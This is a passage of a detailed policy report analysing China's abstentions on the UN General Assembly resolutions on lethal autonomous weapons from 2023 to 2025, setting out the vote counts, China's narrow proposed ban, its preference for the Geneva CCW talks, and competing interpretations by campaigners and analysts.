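# China's abstentions on the UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons

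## What the General Assembly voted on and how China voted

China abstained every time the United Nations General Assembly voted on resolutions about lethal autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Yet China says it would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, by which it means weapons with no human involvement.

### The terms and the forums

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch (2024), which wants a treaty against them, describes systems that apply force on the basis of "sensor processing rather than human inputs". Both descriptions are broader than China's "fully autonomous weapons", because they include weapons that pick their own targets but that a person switches on, watches or can call off. States have argued over the definition for years. In September 2026 the 128 countries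 in the Geneva talks agreed on a text that defines LAWS, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but they had not published it when the report appeared.

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. A CCW body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Automated Decision Research, in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), quotes the mandate the parties gave the group in 2023, which is to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Under this mandate, the experts can draft for years without settling whether the result will be a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that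 binds the states that join it) or only a political declaration.

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, so no single state can block a text. A disarmament resolution goes through two votes. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on the draft in October or November and then recommends it to the full Assembly, or plenary, whose vote some weeks later adopts the resolution. The same states vote both times, and the second vote seldom changes the outcome. When the committee approved two other resolutions on military AI in November 2025, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* described the Assembly as "almost certain" to approve them too.

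An abstention is a recorded vote neither for nor against. It does not count towards the majority on either side, so an abstaining state cannot hold up a General Assembly resolution the way an objecting state can hold up a decision in Geneva. Abstaining also differs from not voting. In the 2024 plenary vote on LAWS, 15 states abstained and another 9 did not vote. A delegation can also give an explanation of vote, a short statement of its reasons, before or after the voting.

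### What the Assembly asked for

Austria led the work on all three resolutions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says a cross-regional group of states drafted the first, 78/241, through consultations in Geneva and New York. In it the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the challenges that autonomous weapons raise. Its practical step was to ask the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states and report the full range of them. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the draft also asked him to invite the views of international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The Secretary-General's report appeared in 2024.

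In December 2024, the Assembly moved from collecting views to holding talks. Resolution 79/62 set up informal consultations in New York, open to every state, which took place in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2024) described them as a new forum under UN auspices. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots valued the consultations because all states would take part for the first time, which the CCW, with its smaller membership, could not offer. The Assembly also listed its concerns about the weapons. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* summarises these as including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for escalation, and proliferation to non-state actors.

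Resolution 80/57, of December 2025, turned back towards Geneva. Its full text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), has only four operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly acts or makes a request:

1. The Assembly encourages states to hold further exchanges on the legal, technological, ethical, humanitarian and security sides of the matter.
2. It stresses the urgent need to deal with autonomous weapons in the context of the CCW's objectives, and to bring more states into that treaty.
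3. It calls on the CCW's parties "to work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", within the GGE's mandate and "with a view to future negotiations".
4. It puts the subject on the agenda for the following year.

The Assembly noted the 2025 consultations "with appreciation" but did not order a second round. The wording on future negotiations goes further towards a treaty than anything the Assembly asked of states in the two earlier resolutions, but it sets no date for negotiations to begin. It also does not commit anyone to a legally binding instrument, because the GGE's mandate leaves the nature of the instrument open. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots regretted that the text launched no negotiations.

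Resolution 80/57 does not ban autonomous weapons, though two passages in its preamble could be misread that way. In one, the Assembly reaffirms that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. This restates existing law. In the other, the Assembly notes, without endorsing, the Secretary-General's call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument with a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Assembly did not take up his 2026 deadline for concluding the instrument.

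None of the three resolutions bans a weapon or opens treaty negotiations. They are recommendations and do not bind states. Their concrete results were steps the Assembly can take on its own authority, such as commissioning reports, convening meetings and setting its agenda. A state could favour a ban but dislike a particular resolution about reports and forums, or vote for all three and still oppose any resulting treaty. China's abstentions therefore do not on their face contradict its stated support for a ban, although they may be evidence of how strong that support is.

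### The counts

The table gives votes in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Text | First Committee | Plenary | China in the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241 | November 2023: 164–5–8 | 22 December 2023: 152–4–11 | Abstained |
| Resolution 79/62 | 5 November 2024: 161–3–13 | 2 December 2024: 166–3–15 | Abstained |
| Resolution 80/57 | 6 November 2025: 156–5–8 | 1 December 2025: 164–6–7 | Abstained |
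| Fourth text | October 2026: 163 in favour, rest unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The plenary figures come from UN records: the library entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The countries named below for 2023 are listed by their committee votes, as reported by Computer Weekly from a UN meeting report. Those named for 2024 and 2025 are listed by their plenary votes.

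| Vote | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024, plenary | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye, as in the 2023 committee vote; also Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine |
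| 2025, plenary | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained in all three of these votes, while Russia and Belarus voted against each time. Some other states changed their positions from one vote to the next, but at least 152 voted in favour in every vote. The First Committee held recorded votes on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted in 2025, so a vote alone does not show that the subject is unusually divisive.

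Stop Killer Robots reports that 163 states supported the 2026 text (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The number of states that opposed it or abstained is unconfirmed, as are China's vote and the result of any plenary vote in December 2026. China's three previous abstentions in a row do not establish that it abstained again.

The committee voted on that text after the September agreement in Geneva on a text defining LAWS and before 21 November, when a CCW review conference there decided to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. The Brussels Times, in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), reported that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban and that the deal fell well short of one. An Associated Press report in Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*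 (2026), attributed the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. The Geneva process has therefore moved roughly in the direction set out in 80/57, but it has not settled the question that the GGE's mandate left open.

### Errors to watch for in the record

Writers often mix up the committee and plenary counts. The Stop Killer Robots headline about 161 states voting "at the UN General Assembly" in 2024 uses the committee's count; the plenary's was 166. The wording is defensible, since the First Committee is a committee of the Assembly, but mixing the two counts distorts comparisons between years. From 2023 to 2025, support in the committee fell from 164 to 161 to 156, while in the plenary it rose from 152 to 166 and then slipped to 164. Comparing the 2023 committee vote with the 2024 plenary vote shows a gain of two states, but the gain between the two plenary votes was fourteen. The counts are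 easy to confuse because 164 is both the committee's figure for 2023 and the plenary's for 2025. The comparable figure for the committee's 163 votes in October 2026 is its 156 from 2025, not the plenary's 164.

Much of the gap between the two stages comes from attendance. In 2023, 177 states took part in the committee vote and 167 in the plenary vote on 22 December. In 2025, 169 took part in the committee vote and 177 in the plenary vote. A forum post on the 2024 vote, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes that year's rise from 161 to 166 votes in favour to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Attendance varies, so a small change in the totals is poor evidence that any government has changed its position.

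Draft numbers can also cause confusion, because the committee restarts its numbering every year. L.41 was the LAWS draft in 2025, but in 2024 it was a nuclear disarmament resolution that China voted against. Anyone who looks up China's vote by draft number also needs the session number.

The UN library's entry for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which is resolution 80/57, lists China and Russia among twelve "additional sponsors". This looks like a cataloguing error, since China abstained on the resolution and Russia voted against it. The list also includes Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela, which were already sponsors of the original draft that Austria and twenty other states submitted in October 2025. The entry also cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting, but the vote took place at the 52nd. Perhaps the list belongs to another resolution.

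Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China among the delegations that explained their votes on the LAWS draft. This is some evidence against the library's note, because the committee's rules bar sponsors from explaining their votes on their own texts, as the chair said at the meeting (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). But the list also includes Austria, the resolution's lead sponsor, so it may not separate explanations of vote from other statements. The recorded abstention is much firmer evidence of China's position than the library's note.

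## China's stated position and its reasons for preferring the Geneva talks

China has supported a binding rule on autonomous weapons in principle since 2016, but the ban it describes would cover only a small class of weapons. It wants the CCW's parties to negotiate the rule, and only after they have agreed which weapons it should cover.

### The position from 2016 to 2022

In December 2016 China told the CCW's parties that existing law left a gap. It doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians, thought them incapable of judging proportionality (the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage gained), and foresaw difficulty in holding anyone accountable for their use. States already review new weapons for legality, but China argued that these reviews could not close the gap because they vary from state to state and are not binding.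 *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016) therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modelled on the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The 1995 protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or production.

In 2016 China also called definition and scope "the precondition and basis" for discussing anything else, and it rejected "meaningful human control", a phrase that treaty advocates favour, as too vague. China's demand to settle the definition first predates the first General Assembly resolution by seven years, so it did not originate as an objection to Austria's texts.

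In a position paper for the GGE in April 2018, China listed five features of LAWS. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that China did not repeat its support for a protocol in the paper. It asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" and opposed any prejudged outcome that might impede AI development. Days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation told the GGE that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed the statement and added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week.

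The coalition also asked China what the ban would cover. China replied that it supported banning use, but not development or production, according to a later report by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Under such a ban, a state could design, test, build and stockpile fully autonomous weapons, but not use them. China probably limited the ban to use because, as it repeats in its papers, it does not want arms control to hold back AI research with civilian value. Even this limited ban went further than France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States would go. At the same meeting, all five rejected any move to negotiate new law.

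In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs addressed military AI as a whole in its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. It called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and to make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". It also asked them to restrain their own research and development, train operators and treat humans as ultimately responsible, while defending every country's right to technological progress. The ministry was appealing for national restraint and did not propose a ban or a treaty.

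China again proposed a ban in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the UN issued on 9 August. China (2022) had circulated the text in July. Under the proposal, states would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The Secretary-General later recommended a broadly similar two-tier approach, but China would leave much of the regulation to individual governments, which should decide on measures "based on their own national situation".

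China's 2022 wording on the first tier is also less clear than its 2018 answer, which limited the proposed ban to use, but it does not clearly withdraw that limit. In 2022 China suggested a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", which could mean a ban on having them at all. But it again took the blinding-laser protocol as its example, and that protocol does not prohibit development or production. For research and development, China asked only for "self-restraint".

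### Which weapons the ban would cover

China's 2018 and 2022 papers list the same five features in almost the same words. China used them to describe LAWS in general in 2018, but only unacceptable LAWS in 2022, when it added that this classification would not hinder further discussion of how to define LAWS. Anyone who quotes the five features as "China's definition of LAWS" is therefore quoting the 2018 position.

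In the 2022 paper, China proposed prohibiting only weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Kania read the 2018 list the same way, so that a weapon would not count if it had a failsafe that allowed a shutdown, or if it could distinguish legitimate targets and involved a human even to a limited degree. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* likewise calls the five "essential features".

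The scope of the ban is a little unclear because China introduced the 2022 list with the words "should include but not limited to", so states could add features to it. If a weapon had to have the added features as well, the ban would cover even fewer weapons. China also invited more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution, which suggests that it did not regard the list as finished.

One example of how the test works is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose that it picks its own target from a preset type, such as tanks, that its software does not change in flight, and that an operator can recall it.

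| Feature | China's description in 2022 | The recallable munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal payload and means | Present: it carries a warhead |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task" | Probably absent: the operator can still intervene |
| No possibility of termination | Once the operation starts, there is no way to end it | Absent: the operator can recall it |
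| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Absent: it looks for tanks |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations | Absent: its software stays fixed |

The munition falls outside the ban, and its recall function alone would exclude it. Yet it selects and attacks targets without further human action, so it is a lethal autonomous weapon in the broad sense that many other states use. It would also fit the Chinese military's own definition of an AI weapon. A 2011 dictionary of People's Liberation Army terms, quoted by Kania, defines one as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

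If the munition had no recall function or other means of control after launch, it would have the first three features. It would still search only for tanks and would not learn, so it would remain outside the ban. But it would not be acceptable either, because China requires acceptable weapons to stay under human control at all times and to allow humans to suspend them at any time. It would therefore belong to neither of the two categories China proposed. Even the recallable version might fail the test for acceptable weapons if an enemy jammed its radio link, or if the operator could no longer call it off in its final dive.

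China bases its argument for a narrow ban on what it calls the killing chain, the steps from observing a target to attacking it. Autonomy at one step does not necessarily make an attack indiscriminate, and a reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without killing anyone. China therefore said a general prohibition could "undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries" and even their right to use the technology peacefully. It asked the GGE to separate offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. A ban that ignored these differences could cover systems that shoot down incoming missiles as well as those that target soldiers.

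Much of the technology has civilian uses, and China also warned that broadening the discussion brings out more disagreements and makes any result harder to reach. This seems reasonable up to a point. A narrow ban that the main military powers accept could protect more people than a broad one they ignore, but only if it covers weapons that someone would otherwise use. It is doubtful that any military wants a weapon with all five features, so critics call the ban empty.

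### Why Geneva, and why not yet

China's statements to the First Committee address both where and when states should negotiate. In the *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published that October, the delegation called the CCW "the most appropriate forum". It said states needed to negotiate and reach a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and hoped all parties would agree on definition, characterisation and scope as soon as possible.

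The delegation repeated both claims a year later, in the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). It now said the instrument should come "when the conditions are mature". The change from "ripe" to "mature" probably means nothing, since either word can translate the Chinese phrase in the 2025 statement. A difference between the statement's English and Chinese versions matters more. In the English, states "should seek consensus" on working characterisations and the scope of regulation before they negotiate. In the Chinese, they should first reach agreement on these matters, so only the Chinese wording makes agreement a condition for negotiating.

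Neither statement contains a date or any other test of when conditions would be mature. In September 2026 the Geneva talks agreed on a text defining LAWS, which may meet part of the condition. But the CCW works by consensus, so China can help decide whether its condition is ever met.

China made its fullest recent case for the CCW in a *Working paper* (2025) that the UN issued on 27 November, four days before the plenary vote on resolution 80/57. China said the convention has an "irreplaceable role" in dealing with the humanitarian harm that conventional weapons cause. It called for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns", and for decisions by consensus. It responded to the complaint that the CCW has too few members by saying that the remaining states should join. It supported further work by the GGE within its mandate and wanted substantive progress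 as soon as possible, but it did not repeat its support for a binding instrument on LAWS.

A state with a large military has good reasons to prefer a body that decides by consensus, most obviously that other states cannot outvote it. The General Assembly can start a treaty process and adopt the result by majority. It did so with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and a decade later Cuba still complained that the vote had come before the negotiations were finished. China joined the treaty after it was adopted, so its preference for consensus does not mean it rejects every treaty made by vote.

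China may also be concerned about reciprocity. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government that gives up a weapon while its rivals keep theirs may regret it. Lithuania made this argument in the First Committee in November 2025 when it explained why it was leaving the treaties that ban cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. Russia belongs to neither treaty and has used both weapons in Ukraine, and Lithuania said it could not accept "unilateral constraints" in those conditions. If China applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, it would want the United States and Russia in the negotiations before it accepts limits, and both take part in the GGE.

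Many governments share China's preference for the Geneva talks. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), the United Kingdom, speaking for fifteen states including Japan, Canada and Sweden, insisted that any future negotiations take place within the CCW. The United States argued in 2023 that the CCW brings together diplomatic, military, legal and technical experts, and opposed a parallel process elsewhere.

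The CCW also suits a state that wants no treaty at all, since it can block one there. Russia rejects any new binding instrument, and it defends the forum in much the same language as China, with the same emphasis on balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests. China says it wants an instrument eventually, but its preference for Geneva, though consistent with that aim, is not evidence of it.

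### Whether China has explained its abstentions

China made these arguments in general debates and CCW papers, not to explain its votes on the Assembly's resolutions, though it had opportunities to do so. The United Nations' *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023) records that Russia, Iran and the United States explained their positions on the first LAWS draft before the committee voted on 1 November 2023. China did not speak at that stage. On 4 November 2025, the British-led group, Russia, Iran and the United States explained their positions on the third draft, and China again said nothing about it. The committee then postponed its vote to 6 November because Austria had found errors in the circulated text.

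China may have explained its position after the 2025 vote, but Reaching Critical Will's list of explanations is too unclear to confirm this. The text of such an explanation would be better evidence of why China abstained than any general statement. Without that text, the reason can only be inferred.

Iran's explanation of its 2025 abstention makes it plausible that China abstained for the reasons in its general statements. Iran said that the draft did not clearly define the weapons or its scope, and that the GGE was the most appropriate forum. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had published much the same two points a week earlier, without connecting them to the vote. Both objections apply to parts of the resolutions. In 2024 the Assembly created consultations in New York, outside the CCW, and in 2025 it called for work "with a view to future negotiations" before states had agreed on what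 to regulate. The objections apply least to the 2023 resolution, whose practical step was to commission a report. Russia nevertheless said in its explanation of vote that it saw in that text an intention to move the subject from the CCW to the United Nations. China may have seen it the same way, but its general statements do not show whether it did.

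## How treaty advocates and other critics read the votes

No explanation from China for its abstentions has been confirmed, so outsiders have offered their own interpretations. Campaigners for a treaty treat the votes mainly as a measure of demand for one, and describe many of the states that did not vote in favour as heavy investors in military AI. Some specialists on the Chinese military think China is hedging, gaining credit for backing a ban that it has defined too narrowly to affect its own weapons programmes. The main statement of this theory was made before the first Assembly vote.

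### The majorities as evidence of demand for a treaty

In Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), published twelve days after the first plenary vote, arms advocacy director Mary Wareham argued that the resolution's wide support "shows that governments are prepared to take action", and she wanted them to move to a treaty without delay. After the second vote, in December 2024, she wrote for Human Rights Watch that "wide and growing" support showed a "strong appetite for tackling fundamental concerns". Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) described a "widespread desire" among states for progress towards new law. Marius Pletsch, a German member of the campaign quoted in *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), called the committee vote a "historic milestone" towards a binding instrument.

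The argument is strongest for states that had already asked for a treaty elsewhere. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed a communiqué calling for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, and Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 countries that considered a treaty necessary, urgent and achievable. It is reasonable to see a vote for the Assembly's text by one of these countries as part of a longer effort to get a treaty.

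A government could vote for one of these resolutions and still work against a treaty. Jiji Press' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) lists the United States among the 152 states in favour and says they hoped to speed up discussions on regulation. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, the United States "vigorously opposed" including a mandate for treaty negotiations in the Assembly's next resolution.

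Stop Killer Robots' own figures also show that the yes votes overstate support for a treaty. In November 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported the campaign's count of 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted only 98 that had backed one by the midpoint of that month's CCW review conference. Fewer still were ready to negotiate from the GGE's draft text. Brazil spoke for 42 such countries in September 2025, and a year later Automated Decision Research put the number at over 70.

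| What states supported | Date | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| The Assembly's resolution, in committee | October 2026 | 163 |
| A legally binding instrument, by the campaign's count | November 2026 | 130 |
| A legally binding instrument, at the CCW review conference | November 2026 | 98 |
| Negotiations based on the GGE's text | September 2026 | Over 70 |

Even if all 130 supporters of a binding instrument voted for the October text, at least 33 of its votes came from states that the campaign does not count as supporters. The last two rows are harder to compare with the Assembly vote because the CCW has fewer members. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) puts attendance at the review conference at a little over 120 states, so 98 would be a large majority there too. The campaigners are probably right that most governments want a treaty, since 130 is about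 two thirds of the UN's membership. But governments' statements about a treaty are better evidence of this than their votes on these resolutions.

A yes vote also required little of a state. In 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that set up consultations in New York, and 96 attended them the following May, according to Stop Killer Robots. Some small missions may have lacked the staff to go, but the attendance suggests that many of the governments that voted yes did not treat the subject as a priority. It is also unclear that support was growing as Wareham described, because the committee count fell between 2023 and 2024 while the plenary count rose.

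### The campaign's disappointment with the texts

Stop Killer Robots celebrated the majorities but criticized the resolutions. In 2023 it said the first did "not go far enough to call for negotiations". It called both the second and the third "extremely disappointing". Alexander Kmentt, Austria's chief disarmament official, was central to the work on the 2024 text. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that he was sorry it provided for only two days of consultations and did not focus more explicitly on regulation.

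Stop Killer Robots blamed "a small number of highly-militarised states" for weakening the 2024 draft. But no state can veto a resolution in the General Assembly. If most governments wanted to launch negotiations at once, the sponsors could have put a stronger text to the vote and accepted a smaller majority. Instead, as the campaign acknowledged, they took care to support the GGE's existing mandate. The large majorities therefore partly reflect the modest wording, and they don't show how many states would have voted to open negotiations.

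In 2025 Stop Killer Robots wanted a resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked governments to declare in the First Committee that they intended to start negotiations urgently, and then to support a mandate for a new CCW protocol at the November review conference. The campaign did not get that mandate. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and avoided the word "negotiate".

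### The abstainers as military investors

Human Rights Watch draws attention to which states withheld support as well as how many gave it. In January 2024 it listed the states that had voted against the first resolution or abstained, and said that five of them (China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye) "have been investing heavily" in military AI to develop autonomous weapons for air, land and sea. That December it said the same of "many" of the 18 states that had opposed the second resolution or abstained, without saying which.

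Human Rights Watch does not say that these investments caused the votes, though a reader could easily infer it. The inference is plausible for China, since a state developing such weapons has a reason to avoid encouraging a treaty against them. But neither press release identifies a Chinese programme or gives a figure for Chinese spending. The United States also voted yes in 2023 despite its investment, three years after its army began weapons tests of an autonomous ground vehicle called Origin in Arizona.

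Campaigners seldom name China among the states holding up a treaty. Human Rights Watch accused some states, "notably India, Israel, Russia, and the United States," of repeatedly using the CCW's consensus rule to block negotiations. In September 2026, according to the news site Citizen Digital, Stop Killer Robots director Nicole van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the Geneva text. Two months later she told Newsweek that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, and gave the United States, Israel and Russia as examples. Deen likewise said the strongest resistance at the review conference came from the United States and Russia.

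These campaigners have strong reason to name any state that blocks a treaty, so China's absence from their lists suggests that they do not see it as one of the main obstacles. The omission does not show that China was helpful, because none of the lists is presented as complete and China may have had no need to obstruct talks that others were already obstructing.

### The hedging reading

Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, made the main case that China was hedging in April 2018. On the day China told the GGE it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, its air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous swarms of drones. Kania thought this showed that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it building such weapons. She described its position as "strategic ambiguity", with an "apparent preference for optionality".

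On this reading, China appears more willing to accept limits than the United States or Russia while giving up almost nothing, because the ban would cover only the use of a very narrow class of weapons. Kania thought such a ban could be merely symbolic and could implicitly legitimise developing every system outside it, including some fully autonomous ones.

Kania also suggested a more aggressive motive. The Chinese military has a concept of legal warfare, in which a state uses law to restrict an adversary or make its conduct look illegitimate. China might therefore hope that talk of a ban would pressure the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion on the issue. She saw a precedent in cyber policy, where China denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while building up its own offensive capabilities.

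Kania offered this motive only as a possibility, and some of her evidence counts against it. China has at times accepted arms control treaties that constrained it. She also doubted that its military would use fully autonomous weapons in battle, partly because the technology was still unreliable and partly because Chinese commanders value centralised control. She argued that they hesitate to give much freedom even to human subordinates, so they are unlikely to give it to machines.

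Her evidence that China was developing autonomous weapons was mainly the 2018 swarm contest and the military's work on swarm intelligence, electronic warfare and AI support for commanders. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) reported significant investments in robotics, swarming and machine learning by the Chinese military and defence industry. The weapons that China advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles, and Kania found it difficult to judge how sophisticated they were. This is good evidence that China wanted more autonomy in its weapons, but weaker evidence that it had weapons a broader ban would have prohibited, and it is too old to establish what China has now.

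*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a study of Chinese official, military and academic writing, supports the idea that the ambiguity is deliberate. One of the three principles it identifies is a "strategic use of ambiguity" to balance international cooperation with national security. Another is human control led by the Communist Party, which fits Kania's account of a military that dislikes losing control. The study also found that Chinese writers debate how to govern military AI and do not reject ethics, though they prefer frameworks based on national sovereignty to universal ones. It covers only what Chinese institutions and scholars write about these weapons, so it adds little to the evidence about what China is building.

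Kania's theory was meant to explain why China would support a narrow ban, and it doesn't by itself explain why China would abstain in the General Assembly. Voting yes on a nonbinding resolution would have earned China more credit with little apparent downside. China may have thought that a yes vote would help establish a broader definition, or a forum where it could be outvoted, but this goes beyond what Kania argued.

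Critics accuse China of hedging by keeping its options open while getting credit for supporting a ban. Other military powers also keep their options open, which makes China's behaviour look less unusual but does not refute the charge. The United States and Russia openly rejected a ban in 2018, so they did not get credit for supporting one. Bode and colleagues (2023) examined how China, Russia and the United States pursue technologies related to autonomous weapons and how they take part in the CCW debate. They concluded that the three countries' differing approaches make agreement hard to reach, especially in a forum that works by consensus.

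### Whether the narrow ban would cost China anything

Critics who say the ban China supports would require it to give up nothing point to China's definition of the banned weapons. The definition lists five features, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon. Commanders who value control would not want such a weapon. If Kania is right that the Chinese military's culture leads its commanders to value control, China could sincerely support the ban without giving up any weapon it wants.

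China's defenders can point out that it accepts a binding instrument in principle, unlike several of its rivals. A ban on weapons that nobody yet wants can also be useful, because governments find it easier to give up a weapon before their armed forces depend on it. China's 2022 proposal would also regulate the weapons it did not prohibit. A binding duty to keep those weapons under human control, and to be able to suspend them at any time, could rule out some that militaries want.

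Regulation would be the best answer to the charge if China proposed making those duties binding and specific, but China would leave much of the detail to individual governments, which could judge their own weapons leniently. The proposed ban may also cover only use, so a broader definition would not necessarily stop China from developing the weapons.

The definition that states agreed on at the Geneva talks in September 2026, which China could have blocked, may be a better test. If it includes weapons that lack some of China's five features, China has accepted a broader definition of LAWS than its own. That would weaken the charge somewhat, although a state can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon without agreeing to ban all such weapons.

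### Two misstatements

In a 2022 working paper, China proposed to prohibit only some LAWS, but some people believe it wants to ban all autonomous weapons. In one online argument about whether democracies should renounce them, a commenter linked to the paper as proof that China considers all LAWS "unacceptable" and wants every country to ban them.

The General Assembly has not asked states to stop developing these weapons. Its first resolution on LAWS, 78/241, asked for a report, and neither of the next two called for a moratorium. *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Moratorium*, an anonymous and undated web page, wrongly reports that the Assembly called for a global moratorium on developing and deploying fully autonomous weapons, and says this was the first time it had formally addressed the subject. A reader who believed the page could also mistake China's abstentions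 for a refusal to halt its weapons programmes.

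## Testing the explanations against the voting record

China explained its first abstention on 1 November 2023, after the First Committee had voted. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the Chinese delegate, Zhang Junjie, said that the CCW was the proper venue and that new discussions in the General Assembly would have "a negative impact on the existing process". Zhang also said that the draft overlooked the word "lethal" and so confused lethal autonomous weapons systems with autonomous weapons systems, which China regards as a different concept.

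China explained its vote in 2023, so its stated reasons for that year do not have to be inferred from its general statements. Reaching Critical Will also lists China among the delegations that explained their votes in 2024 and 2025, but the wording of those explanations is unconfirmed. Governments have reasons they do not state, so China's explanations should be checked against how it and others voted.

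### What each explanation predicts

If China objected mainly to the forum, it should have resisted most when the Assembly set up talks outside the CCW and least when the Assembly sent the work back to the CCW.

If China objected to the substance or timing, the venue should have mattered less. It would have withheld support from any text that defined the weapons too broadly or pushed towards negotiations before states had agreed on what to regulate.

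If China wanted to keep its military options open, it would have avoided endorsing anything that might lead to limits on weapons it may want. It would also have resisted such limits in Geneva once states began to draft them.

The last two explanations are hard to separate. A government that sincerely thinks a treaty needs a precise definition will insist on one, and so will a government that wants a narrow definition to protect its weapons programmes. Both would probably abstain on these resolutions. The forum explanation is easier to test because the Assembly changed its position on the forum between 2024 and 2025.

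### The change of text

The sponsors of the 2024 resolution tried to reassure supporters of the CCW by saying that the New York consultations should complement the GGE's work and inviting the GGE's chair to brief the participants. The 2025 resolution dropped the consultations and shifted its focus back to the CCW. A state that objected only to the New York forum had much less reason to abstain in 2025, but China abstained again.

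India responded differently, abstaining in 2024 and voting yes in 2025. In *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2024), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN said, as one reason for abstaining, that parallel mandates would duplicate the GGE's work and waste effort and resources. In *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2025), the mission still considered the CCW the appropriate forum but acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns".

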